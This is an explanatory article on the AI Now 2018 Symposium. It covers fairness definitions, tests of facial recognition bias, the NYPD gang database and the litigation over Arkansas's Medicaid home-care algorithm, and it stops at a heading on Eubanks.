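# The AI Now 2018 Symposium: Ethics, Organizing and Accountability

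## The event and its organizers' argument

The AI Now 2018 Symposium, titled "Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability", was a free public event about the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University (NYU), held it at the university's Skirball Center on the evening of 16 October 2018. It was the third in an annual series. More than 1,000 people registered, according to *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018). Columbia University's event listing, *AI Now 2018 Symposium* (2018), said the organizers planned a livestream for everyone else.

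The program had three panels. The first covered facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. The second covered AI, social inequality and austerity, and the third brought together research and labor organizing. The program also included a session on lawsuits challenging the use of algorithms. Its recording, listed on the video page *Research, organizing, and activism*, is less than nine minutes long.

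Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founders of the AI Now Institute, gave the opening talk. The institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability* includes a long excerpt, in which they named ten speakers.

| Speaker | Post or work in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Philip Alston | United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights |
| Kevin De Liban | Attorney at Legal Aid of Arkansas |
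| Virginia Eubanks | Author of *Automating Inequality* |
| Timnit Gebru | AI research scientist, co-author of a study of facial recognition errors by skin color and gender |
| Sherrilyn Ifill | President of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organization |
| Nicole Ozer | Leader of a test of Amazon's facial recognition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
| Rashida Richardson | Director of policy research at AI Now |
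| Vincent Southerland | Executive director of NYU's center for race, inequality and the law |
| Lucy Suchman | Scholar of human-computer interaction |
| Astra Taylor | Author of "The Automation Charade", an essay on hidden labor |

The speakers were largely critics. Crawford and Whittaker introduced no one as a defender of a company's software or principles, or of an agency's use of either, so the audience heard the other side's arguments mostly from opponents summarizing them.

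The founders were closer to the industry than this suggests. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research as well as NYU. Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research Group, according to the program for Whittaker's keynote *AI, Neuroscience, and the Ethics of Automating 'Normal'* (2018). Both companies were criticized that evening.

They had worked together since 2016, when they chaired the first symposium in partnership with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Obama. A year later, at the MIT Media Lab, they said the office had stopped working on AI policy under President Trump, and announced their own research institute, with the ACLU as its first partner. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) contains the text of that talk. The institute opened at NYU in November 2017. Amba Kak was its co-executive director in November 2025, according to the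 events site GarysGuide.

### The opening talk

Crawford and Whittaker began by showing the audience a timeline of the year's news about the social effects of AI and the technology industry. It was drawn from a database that Varoon Mathur, a fellow at the institute, had helped them build. They said that in a normal year the biggest story would have been Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to try to sway elections in the United States and Britain, but 2018 had other stories that rivaled it. Self-driving cars had killed people. IBM's Watson, a system for advising doctors, had recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance program, had set off a wave of tech worker organizing, meaning collective action by technology companies' employees and contractors over working conditions or what their companies build.

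Two items on the list show why the founders did not treat all these cases as engineering failures. British authorities used voice recognition software to detect immigration fraud, and cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Better software might have prevented much of that. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its risk assessment program to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. Greater accuracy would not have helped there, because officials had already decided what the program would recommend.

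The timeline of scandals is limited as evidence because Mathur's database collected newsworthy events, which are mostly bad. It cannot show how often such systems fail or whether the people they replaced did better, but it does establish that the failures occurred in many fields within twelve months, which is all the next step of the talk required.

In support of their claim about public opinion, the founders said that about six years earlier only a few researchers, such as Latanya Sweeney and Cynthia Dwork, were publishing on bias in AI and large data systems, and that such work now appeared constantly. That week the press had revealed that Amazon's experimental software for ranking job applicants marked down résumés containing the word "women". In July the ACLU had run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition service and obtained 28 false matches, in which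 the software linked one person's face to another person's record.

People in the field agreed that bias was a problem but not on how to fix it. Crawford and Whittaker saw them dividing into two camps, one rushing to technical fixes and the other hoping that ethics codes would solve the problem. Ethics codes are voluntary statements of principles that a company or profession adopts, usually without outside enforcement. Crawford and Whittaker called technical approaches "necessary" but not sufficient, and ethics codes a good start. They thought both lacked accountability, meaning arrangements that make those who build or use a system answer for it to others who can impose consequences. They said the biggest unanswered question was how to create lasting forms of accountability.

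### The case for toolkits and principles

The technical camp had produced working tools. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free software toolkit with nine algorithms for reducing bias that developers can apply at several stages, from data preparation to model training. Google published the What-If Tool, a dashboard for comparing the effects of different fairness measures. Microsoft offered a package that trains a yes-or-no classifier under a fairness constraint the developer chooses, and Facebook built an internal tool called Fairness Flow.

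All of these depend on a mathematical definition of fairness, and Whittaker and colleagues, following the researchers Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, sorted the common definitions into three families:

- **Anti-classification** requires a model to ignore attributes such as race or sex, and often also stand-ins for them such as ZIP codes.
- **Classification parity** requires equal performance across groups. A lender's model, for instance, should turn down the same share of creditworthy applicants whether they are Black or white.
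- **Calibration** requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Among defendants with the same risk score, the same share should go on to reoffend, whatever their race.

The definitions conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court's software labels defendants as high risk, of whom 60 percent reoffend, or low risk, of whom 20 percent do, and that both rates are the same in groups A and B. The scores are then calibrated. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in group B. The software must then label 75 people in A and 25 in B as high risk. It wrongly gives that label to 30 of the 50 people in A who will not reoffend, or 60 percent, and to 10 of the 70 in B, or about 14 percent. This gap arises without any programming error. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can satisfy calibration or equal error rates but,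 outside special cases, not both.

This limits the toolkits, but it is also the best argument for them. An agency that never measures its error rates still chooses between the two kinds of fairness without knowing it. A toolkit shows developers this choice while they can still change or abandon the system. Ignoring sensitive attributes is no substitute for measuring. Women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a risk score that leaves out sex tends to overstate women's risk. Whittaker and colleagues accepted that fairness measures can inform discussion of a system's purpose, and they welcomed the technical work as a sign that the field took bias seriously.

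They worried about what happens when people use the measures without knowing their limits, as the researchers do. The consulting firm Accenture was already describing its internal tools as a way to "essentially eliminate the bias in algorithms", a claim the mathematics does not support. Amazon's recruiting software provides evidence on both sides. The company found the bias, which supports measurement, but its engineers could not remove it by adjusting the program to treat the offending terms more fairly, and they gave up the project.

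On stage the founders went further and said that some tools, "regardless of accuracy, may be unfair to be used at all". The written report gives the example of a program that forecasts crime accurately but is used by a police force to harass communities of color. This is called structural bias, unequal treatment that comes from institutions and social conditions and persists even if each decision is consistent. A toolkit that examines only the program's data and outputs cannot detect it. The founders' other complaint, that companies were "sending in more AI to fix AI", is less fair to the toolkits, which mostly contain statistical tests and adjustments. It applies better to Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had mentioned AI more than 30 times in testimony to Congress as an answer to the company's troubles.

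There was also a case for company principles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven in June 2018, including "be socially beneficial" and "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", along with a list of applications the company would not pursue, such as weapons. Another principle was headed "Be accountable to people", as Amnesty International noted in *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019). A company can adopt such rules within weeks, while the founders themselves complained that Washington had done nothing. Principles can also forbid things that are legal, and Amnesty International, despite its criticism, thought ethical guidelines useful when they set a higher standard than existing rights protections.

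Published principles also give outsiders a standard to cite when they criticize a company. When journalists revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China, human rights groups could call it a breach of Google's own rules, but they could not make Google stop. The public could not tell who would oversee the principles, and Google had named no ethics board. Crawford and Whittaker saw this as the flaw in the whole approach, and they cited a recent study in which software engineers did not commonly change their behavior after being shown a code of ethics.

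### Five research themes

The rest of the talk set out where the founders thought accountability might come from, under five themes drawn from the institute's work.

The first was the raw materials, labor and waste involved in AI. *Anatomy of an AI System*, which Crawford and Vladan Joler had published a month earlier, traces what it takes to make an Amazon Echo, a voice-operated speaker, answer a spoken command and dispose of the hardware. The chain runs from lithium mines in Bolivia through container shipping, workers who label training data and Amazon's data centers to waste heaps in Ghana, Pakistan and China. The founders spoke of "black boxes stacked on black boxes", because trade secrets and untraceable suppliers hide the chain as thoroughly as code hides a calculation. Théophile Lenoir (2018), a policy officer at the French think tank Institut Montaigne, made a related point in *Thoughts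 from New York*, his piece on the symposium. Drawing on an article by Crawford and Mike Ananny, he argued that publishing a program's code, which many people expect to make it accountable, does not reveal the other systems, contracts and informal decisions behind it.

The second topic was hidden labor. Astra Taylor coined "fauxtomation" for systems that companies present as seamless AI but that depend on large amounts of poorly paid human work, such as labeling images or screening posts. The International Labour Organization surveyed 3,500 such workers in 75 countries and found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage. Taylor also argued that talk of automation weakens the position of workers who ask for more pay. In support, Whittaker and colleagues cited a McDonald's in Chicago that installed ordering kiosks and reopened with more employees than before, though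 one restaurant is weak evidence about automation in general.

The talk's most concrete hopes came from its third theme, law. "Accountability rarely works without liability at the back end," the founders said. They pointed to the European Union's new data protection law, a California privacy law and a New York City task force on automated decision systems, software that makes or guides official decisions about people, such as what benefits they receive or whether to investigate them. Lawyers were also challenging such systems in court, mainly on the grounds of due process, the legal right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a government decision. They were often obstructed by trade secrecy, a legal claim that lets a vendor withhold how its product works. The institute itself proposed algorithmic impact assessments, public reviews of a system's purpose and likely effects before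 an agency adopts it.

The fourth theme was inequality. The founders raised a growing concern that AI is not equally available to all, and that those who own the systems and the data may grow richer at everyone else's expense. The fifth was the need for new coalitions, in which organizers and civil society groups would work with researchers to assess AI systems and protect the people most at risk. The talk therefore closed with the lines, "Because AI isn't just tech. AI is power, and politics, and culture."

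### The AI Now 2018 Report

In December 2018 the institute published its annual report, by Whittaker, Crawford and eight colleagues. The report repeats much of the opening talk nearly word for word and adds ten recommendations in answer to the question the talk had left open.

Under several of the recommendations, companies should waive trade secrecy for software they sell to governments, give employees a seat on the board, admit outside auditors, and protect staff who organize, blow the whistle or refuse a project on grounds of conscience. They should also confront discrimination in their own workplaces and account for the whole supply chain of an AI system, including its labor and energy. Other recommendations are for consumer protection agencies to police exaggerated claims about AI products, for universities to bring the social sciences and humanities into their AI programs, and for more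 funding for litigation, labor organizing and community participation.

The first two recommendations, on regulation, are in tension. In the first, Whittaker and colleagues opposed a single national AI safety body. They argued that health, education, policing and welfare each have their own hazards and legal history, so existing agencies in each field should oversee AI there, much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. This approach regulates AI by its use, whereas the second recommendation singles out one technology, facial recognition. They wanted national laws to cover it wherever it appears and communities to have the right to reject it in both public and private places. They argued that continual mass surveillance is so dangerous that public notice is not enough and the threshold for consent should be high.

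## Facial recognition and the police

Sherrilyn Ifill began her argument about facial recognition by saying that Americans talk about AI as though it were developing in a separate universe, when their own is "rife with problems of inequality and discrimination" (Quartz, *Algorithms can’t fix societal problems*, 2018). Her main example was the New York City Police Department (NYPD) gang database. Over about six years, the department had compiled the names and personal details of at least 17,500 people it believed to be involved in criminal gangs, according to MIT Technology Review. Ifill estimated that 95 to 99 percent of them were African American, Latino or Asian American.

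She then asked the audience to imagine "marrying facial recognition technology" to a database that presumes people are in a gang. She said this would create a class of people "branded with a kind of criminal tag". A database entry affects someone only when an officer looks it up, but a camera with facial recognition could apply the label to anyone on the list who walked past. Software already known to be less accurate on darker skin would make matters worse. Ifill concluded that the authorities should deal with bias in policing and criminal justice before spending tax money on the technology. Lenoir, reporting on her remarks, added that a person less famous than a member of Congress may have no way to prove the software wrong.

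Her estimate was close to the department's own data. According to the complaint in a lawsuit over the database, as summarized in a federal ruling, *Memorandum Decision and Order* (Cogan, 2025), police added 17,452 people as active gang or crew members between January 2014 and February 2018. Nearly 99 percent were Black or Hispanic, in a city where those groups make up roughly half the population. A Black or Hispanic New Yorker was dozens of times as likely as anyone else to be added. The disparity does not prove bias by itself, because gang membership may differ between groups. The plaintiffs respond that the NYPD admits it does not enter everyone who meets its criteria. They also say it leaves out white groups such as the Proud Boys and the Russian and Albanian criminal organizations.

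### What the tests measured

Two other speakers, Timnit Gebru and Nicole Ozer, had helped measure how well the software worked. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 percent of the subjects had lighter skin. To get a more balanced set, Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. They then recorded how often each product assigned the wrong gender.

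| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall error rate of about 6 percent would not learn that the product failed on one in five darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the test set but at least 61 percent of each product's errors. Differences in photograph quality do not fully explain this disparity. The South African portraits had consistent poses and lighting and included many people with lighter skin and many with darker skin, yet all three products again did worst on darker-skinned women, who accounted for all of Microsoft's errors in that group of portraits.

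The study tested how well software sorts faces into male and female, but police mainly want software that identifies people by comparing their faces with stored ones. Crawford and Whittaker did not mention this difference when they told the audience that the paper was about "facial recognition software". Buolamwini and Gebru called for further work on identification. They also cited more direct evidence from earlier research, which had found that recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

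In a lecture six weeks before the symposium, *Understanding the limitations of AI*, Gebru (2018) pointed out that vendors did not have to test whether a model suited its task or publish audit results. Gebru proposed a datasheet of standard information for each dataset and trained model.

Ozer, the technology and civil liberties director of the ACLU of Northern California, had led the test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the face of every current member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University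 of California, Berkeley, independently verified the results, according to BuzzFeed News.

Snow wrote that nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up only 20 percent of Congress. Whittaker and colleagues misreported this as an error rate of nearly 40 percent for non-white members, against 5 percent for white members. The 5 percent is the rate for all members. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* gives a total of 535 members, so about 107 were people of color, and nearly 40 percent of the 28 false matches is about 11. Rekognition therefore wrongly matched about 11 of 107 members of color, or 10 percent, and about 17 of the other 428, or 4 percent. Members of color were about two and a half times as likely to be wrongly matched as their colleagues. This gap is serious but far smaller than the eightfold one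 in the AI Now report, and 28 errors are too few to measure it precisely.

The overall rate may be the more alarming result, because it rises with the number of photographs the police search. The sheriff's department in Washington County, Oregon, used Rekognition with at least 300,000 mugshots, twelve times as many as the ACLU. If each photograph had the same chance of a false match as in the ACLU's test, police searching 300,000 photographs at the default setting would get a false match for nearly half of the people they looked up who were not in the database.

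### The case for police use

Amazon objected mainly to the ACLU's use of the default setting. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. An Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the default of 80 percent was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company advised police to use at least 95 percent. A higher threshold excludes more false matches, but also some true ones. Since the ACLU tested only the default, it is unknown from its result how many of the 28 errors would have remained at a higher threshold.

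Snow replied that Amazon did not ask customers what they used the service for, set the same default for all of them, and at that time recommended 80 percent for human faces on its website. This is a good answer about Amazon's conduct, since advice that a police department can overlook is not a reliable safeguard, but it does not show how well the software performs when officers use it carefully.

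Amazon also said that an unrepresentative set of stored photographs could skew the results. Whittaker and colleagues thought this counted against the company, because the history of racial bias in criminal justice makes most police databases unrepresentative.

Police and Amazon defended the technology by citing its benefits to the public. South Wales Police had cited the "public benefit" to justify its use in June 2018, and the police chief of Orlando, Florida, said a planned trial of Rekognition was "to prevent the next tragedy". Amazon pointed to its use in reuniting missing children with their families and fighting human trafficking. The company's spokesperson said police almost always used Rekognition to narrow down the candidates, and people then made the judgment.

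This case is stronger than the ACLU's test might suggest. Without the software, a detective who has a picture of a robber but no name must rely on witnesses, tips and colleagues' memories, which also produce mistakes. Neither the ACLU nor Buolamwini and Gebru compared the software with those methods. If detectives treat a match only as a lead and check it properly, an innocent person who is falsely matched should face questioning but not arrest. Some of the errors also looked fixable. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the companies' training data contained too few faces like those their products misjudged, and a company can add more.

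Rick Smith, chief executive of the police equipment maker Axon, said facial recognition was not yet accurate enough for operational decisions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation of the technology.

### Whether better accuracy answers the objection

More accurate software would answer part of Ifill's argument, since fewer people would come under suspicion because they resembled someone else. But the remaining false matches would still affect only people whose photographs are in the set that police search. If 99 percent of those people are Black or Hispanic, about 99 percent of the people wrongly identified will be too, even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

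Greater accuracy also does not help people whom the software identifies correctly but the police have listed wrongly. One plaintiff in the New York lawsuit, who used the pseudonym Chris Cooper, says he has never belonged to a gang. According to the complaint, in 2017 officers stopped a car in which he was a passenger, ran his name through a device and found him in the database. They searched his pockets but not the driver's, found a pocketknife and held him for twelve hours on a weapons charge that was later dismissed. The officers did this without facial recognition, and a perfectly accurate camera would only have let them identify him sooner, without asking his name. The founders' remark that greater accuracy "does not address core fairness issues" is true of cases like his.

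The same example shows the limits of Ifill's argument. Her complaint is about the database, so it applies to a name search as much as to facial recognition. A police department could avoid much of it by searching a broader set of photographs, such as driver's license photos. That would spread the risk of a false match more evenly but create more false matches, because each search would involve more faces. Accuracy and the quality of the human check that Amazon relied on matter most in this kind of search.

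Human review did not prevent two false arrests in Detroit that Democracy Now! linked to facial recognition. In 2020 Robert Williams, a Black man, revealed that police had wrongly arrested him over a robbery because of a false match, according to Democracy Now!'s *One Bad Algorithm?*. Officers handcuffed him in front of his wife and daughters. In 2023 Democracy Now! covered the false arrest of a pregnant woman. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and there may be others that nobody has traced to the software. Defendants may also be unable to challenge a match because they don't know about it. Prosecutors did not have to disclose that facial recognition had helped to identify a suspect, according to Biometric Update's 2022 summary of a *Wired* article.

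In 2020, supporters of a ban often cited a finding that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of color than white people. "Up to" means that this was the largest gap found, not a typical one. The ratio also doesn't show how common the errors are. If the software made one false match per million searches for one group and a hundred per million for another, the gap would be hundredfold, but both groups would be misidentified less often than either was in the ACLU's test.

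### Limits on police use

Whittaker and colleagues wanted stricter limits than Ifill's order of priorities required. They wanted communities to have the right to reject facial recognition and the law to forbid links between private and government databases. They also argued that policymakers should not fund the technology's use in public spaces. At the time, no federal law set standards for its use. The scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger went further and argued for an outright ban.

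The report's recommendation also covered affect recognition, software that supposedly reads emotions or personality from a face. Whittaker and colleagues questioned its accuracy, citing psychologists who reject the idea that fixed, universal emotions show plainly on the face. They warned against using it in hiring, insurance, education and policing.

Over the next two years, many legislators and companies moved closer to the critics' position. By October 2019, lawmakers in Massachusetts, Washington, New York and Michigan had introduced bills to strictly limit facial recognition, according to an advocate's article in Common Dreams (2019). Axon had said it would keep the technology off its body cameras for the foreseeable future, and Google had paused sales of facial recognition products to governments. In 2020, Boston voted to end the city's use of the technology. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft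 stepped back from supplying it to police that year, though "to varying degrees", according to Built In's *Counteracting AI Bias*.

These steps did not end police use of facial recognition. When one company paused, police could still buy from others. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, told the BBC that American police had used its software nearly a million times, according to a headline on the reading list in Harvard Kennedy School's *A Discussion with Deborah Raji*. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, has said that police use is increasing and that some agencies rely on it too heavily, according to News From The States and Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI*. The NYPD was still using facial recognition in 2026.

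### The gang database since 2018

Under *Criminal Group Database* (2026), a policy the NYPD published that February, the department's gang database cannot carry out facial recognition analysis. But a footnote allows officers to use photographs from the database as probe images, the pictures they submit for a facial recognition search. This is less than the system Ifill imagined, in which a camera would check passers-by against the database, but a gang label can still lead to a facial recognition search.

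The public knows these rules because the City Council passed a law in 2020 requiring the NYPD to publish a policy for each of its surveillance technologies. The first policy for the database, published in 2021, disclosed how people got onto it. A social media post with language, symbols or colors linked to a gang could count as an admission of membership, and according to the complaint, "Happy birthday gang" was enough. Officers could also add someone who met two criteria from a list that included frequent presence at a known gang location, wearing a gang's colors, and "other".

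In April 2023 the department's inspector general criticized these criteria and found that officers often gave no supporting evidence. The NYPD then dropped the two-item list, but the plaintiffs say it kept the people already added under that list in the database and did not audit the database for errors.

The 2026 policy is stricter on paper. To add someone, police need either the person's own admission or a reasonable belief backed by two independent sources other than the nominating officer, and they must explain the nomination in writing. They review adults' entries every three years and minors' every two, and must usually notify a minor's parent or guardian. Under the policy, an entry is only a lead and does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest.

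So far the changes have reduced the size of the database more than its racial disparity. Courthouse News' *Civil rights groups blast NYPD gang database as racist, arbitrary* (2025) reports that it held about 13,200 active names in April 2025, a quarter fewer than in 2018, and that police had listed children as young as 11. According to the complaint, 98.58 percent of the active names in February 2025 belonged to Black or Hispanic people. Those groups still made up roughly half the population, so a Black or Hispanic New Yorker was about 70 times as likely as anyone else to be on the active list.

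In April 2025, Ifill's old organization, the Legal Defense Fund, and several partners sued the city over the database, as the Fund announced in *Civil Rights and Legal Organizations File Lawsuit* (2025). The NYPD defended the database as a crucial tool against gun violence, much of which it attributes to gangs and crews, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city called the suit "highly speculative" and said one of its claims presupposed that nobody in the database really belonged to a gang, as Lowrey (2025) reported in *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List*. The city has a point, since many entries may well be correct, but the plaintiffs object that the database's rules do not reliably separate those entries from the mistaken ones.

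On 29 December 2025 Cogan allowed the case against the city to go ahead and dismissed only the claims against individual officials. He did not decide whether the database is unlawful, because at this stage a judge takes the facts in a complaint as true. He also refused to let the plaintiffs remain anonymous and declined to let them represent everyone in the database until the two sides had exchanged some evidence. The database was still in dispute in June 2026, when *Under the Gun Part 2* (Chaffers, 2026) described its effects on the communities that police target.

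## Algorithms in public services and the lawsuits against them

The Legal Defense Fund sued over New York's gang database only in 2025, but Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, came to the 2018 symposium with a case his clients had already won. He had challenged software that set the hours of home care for about 8,000 elderly and disabled people in a program called ARChoices. The program is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, and pays caregivers to help with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating.

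### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

For about seventeen years, an Arkansas state nurse visited each person and decided how much care to approve, up to 56 hours a week. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services gave that decision to an algorithm. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes the method. A nurse asked 286 questions, and software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed allowance of between 6 and 81 hours a week. The nurse could no longer move anyone to a different tier. Only about 60 of the answers affected the result, and for some people a one-point difference in a single answer changed the allowance by dozens of hours a month.

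Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of home care a week. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that a new algorithmic system cut her care to 32 hours without explanation.

By May 2016 the change had reduced hours for 47 percent of recipients and raised them for 43 percent, according to department data that later plaintiffs cited. State officials said the nurses' system had invited favoritism and that a more objective test was bound to change some people's hours. Their concern was reasonable, since two nurses may well judge the same person differently, but recipients answered that the state had shown no evidence of favoritism. The officials' argument also doesn't explain why some of the most disabled people lost so much. The seven plaintiffs in the state lawsuit said they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. One of them, Louella Jones, has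 cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis and went from 40 hours to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothing.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor, heads interRAI, the nonprofit research group that designed the assessment. He defended it as a well-studied way to distribute a limited budget. The algorithm determines only how much more care one tier needs than another, and the state decides how many hours each tier gets. Fries had advised officials to phase in reductions and let staff adjust the results, but he said they ignored him.

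### How the errors came to light

When De Liban's clients asked why they had lost hours, the nurses could say only that the computer had decided. In May 2016 Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, whose hours had fallen from 56 to 32, and Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose hours had fallen from 46 to 35. Davis gives these figures in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. De Liban learned how the calculation worked only through the lawsuit.

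At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to work out which tier Jacobs belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the department would restore her hours. The vendor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19 percent of recipients, although he did not consider it an error, and New York used the same version. The vendor did admit a separate coding mistake concerning cerebral palsy that gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly too few hours.

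Some bad results began with the assessors. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, one assessor marked a man with two amputated legs as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Under the old system, a nurse could have ignored that answer when setting the hours.

Individual appeals had exposed none of the software faults, since recipients could hardly point out coding mistakes that the department itself had missed. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, and most of those nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments.

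### What the courts decided

Whittaker and colleagues wrote that Legal Aid won a ruling that the program was "erroneous and unconstitutional", but the rulings were narrower. *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, protected Jacobs's hours until trial but expressly left the assessment tool in use. In the final judgment, *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall ruled for Jacobs on her claim that the department had not given adequate notice of the cut. He rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for people to know how officials decide.

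Marshall ordered the department to explain each reduction in plain terms, with specific references to its method and the person's health. According to Davis, he noted when he later set the legal fees that Legal Aid had failed to prove that the reductions themselves violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The department's letters fell short of due process, but no judge found the algorithm unconstitutional. The judge did not have to decide whether the result in Jacobs's case was "erroneous", because the state admitted the mistake first. The department rewrote its letters and went on using the algorithm.

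In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court on different grounds. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public the substance of a new rule before adopting it. The department's notice had mentioned a merger of two programs and a higher rate for personal care, but not the algorithm. A letter then assured recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily protected the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

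The ban lasted less than a week before legislators approved an emergency rule and the department carried on. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A permanent rule took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen found that the department had adopted it correctly and lifted his ban, according to the court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

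Arkansas was still using the algorithm, under a new rule, when De Liban told the symposium two weeks later that it was "dead and gone and on its way out". It was on its way out, but political pressure was now doing more than the courts to end it. The state lawsuit had mainly forced the department to hold the public argument it had avoided in 2015. This time the department had told the public what the rule did, and people came to object. Two legislative committees recommended against the rule. Another panel let it through, but a legislator there told the protesters that it was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's account, gives much of the credit to workshops, press coverage and videos of clients' lives.

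### The next algorithm

De Liban asked the audience what the state would do in January. Quartz reported that someone shouted "Another algorithm!" and that De Liban agreed, adding that he hoped the state had learned some lessons.

The new system started on schedule in January 2019. Nurses working for a private company, Optum, asked the questions, and an algorithm again sorted people into tiers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the sequel to De Liban's account, reports that the system found 30 percent of recipients ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, although federal rules let people keep their benefits during a timely appeal. The state had made the same mistake under the old system. Legal Aid had told the department about it at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements*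 (2023).

Three people who had gone without care for two or three months sued the officials responsible. The department admitted that it had stopped their care too early but called this a mistake. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let the case continue, even against officials personally. It relied on Jacobs's case to hold that people losing benefits have a clearly established right to adequate notice. The state settled in 2023 for almost $500,000 and promised to fix its appeals process, explain cuts better and keep statistics, which gave people a better chance to contest the algorithm's results.

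### Secrecy and the cost of a lawsuit

A month before the symposium, the AI Now Institute published *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which draws lessons from the Arkansas case and several others. It summarizes a June 2018 workshop where lawyers and technical experts compared their methods. They had won mostly on due process, by showing that an agency gave no notice or explanation, and they expected such cases to become harder as these systems became more common and accepted. One reason, already seen in Arkansas, was that an agency could respond to losing over notice by writing a better letter.

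Due process was also the plaintiffs' best argument against trade secrecy. Houston's school district had used a vendor's software to award teachers bonuses based on their students' test scores, and later to sanction teachers whose students did badly. Nobody in the district could explain or reproduce the teachers' scores, according to Whittaker and colleagues. When teachers asked to examine the method, the district said it belonged to the vendor. Their union sued, and the vendor let the union's expert see the software only under tight restrictions. The expert could not interpret it, which helped the teachers' case because it showed that they had no way to contest their scores.

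In 2017 the judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial but did not order the vendor to open its software. He reasoned that if secret scores denied teachers a fair process, the remedy was to end the district's policy and leave the vendor's secrets intact. The district then settled and stopped using the software. The settlement protected Houston's teachers but not those in other districts with the same product. The AI Now report recommended that vendors waive trade secrecy before selling to governments. Such a waiver would have let the teachers look for errors without a lawsuit.

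Access to the software helps only if people can examine it. In Arkansas, this took a three-day trial, and Legal Aid sought $151,560 in fees for its work. Judge Marshall awarded half of that, plus about $8,000 in costs. Most people who lose home care cannot pay a lawyer even half the requested fees, which is the best argument for the report's recommendation to fund litigation.

The experts at the workshop also worried that attention to faulty software would distract from policy. Some thought officials turned to algorithms to avoid deciding who should go without when money was short. Philip Alston's 2018 United Nations report on poverty in the United States had raised a related issue. It covered scoring systems that used intimate questions to rank homeless people in Los Angeles and San Francisco for housing. A better ranking may help the right person first, but it does not increase the number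 of homes available.

### Eubanks and the Allegheny screening tool

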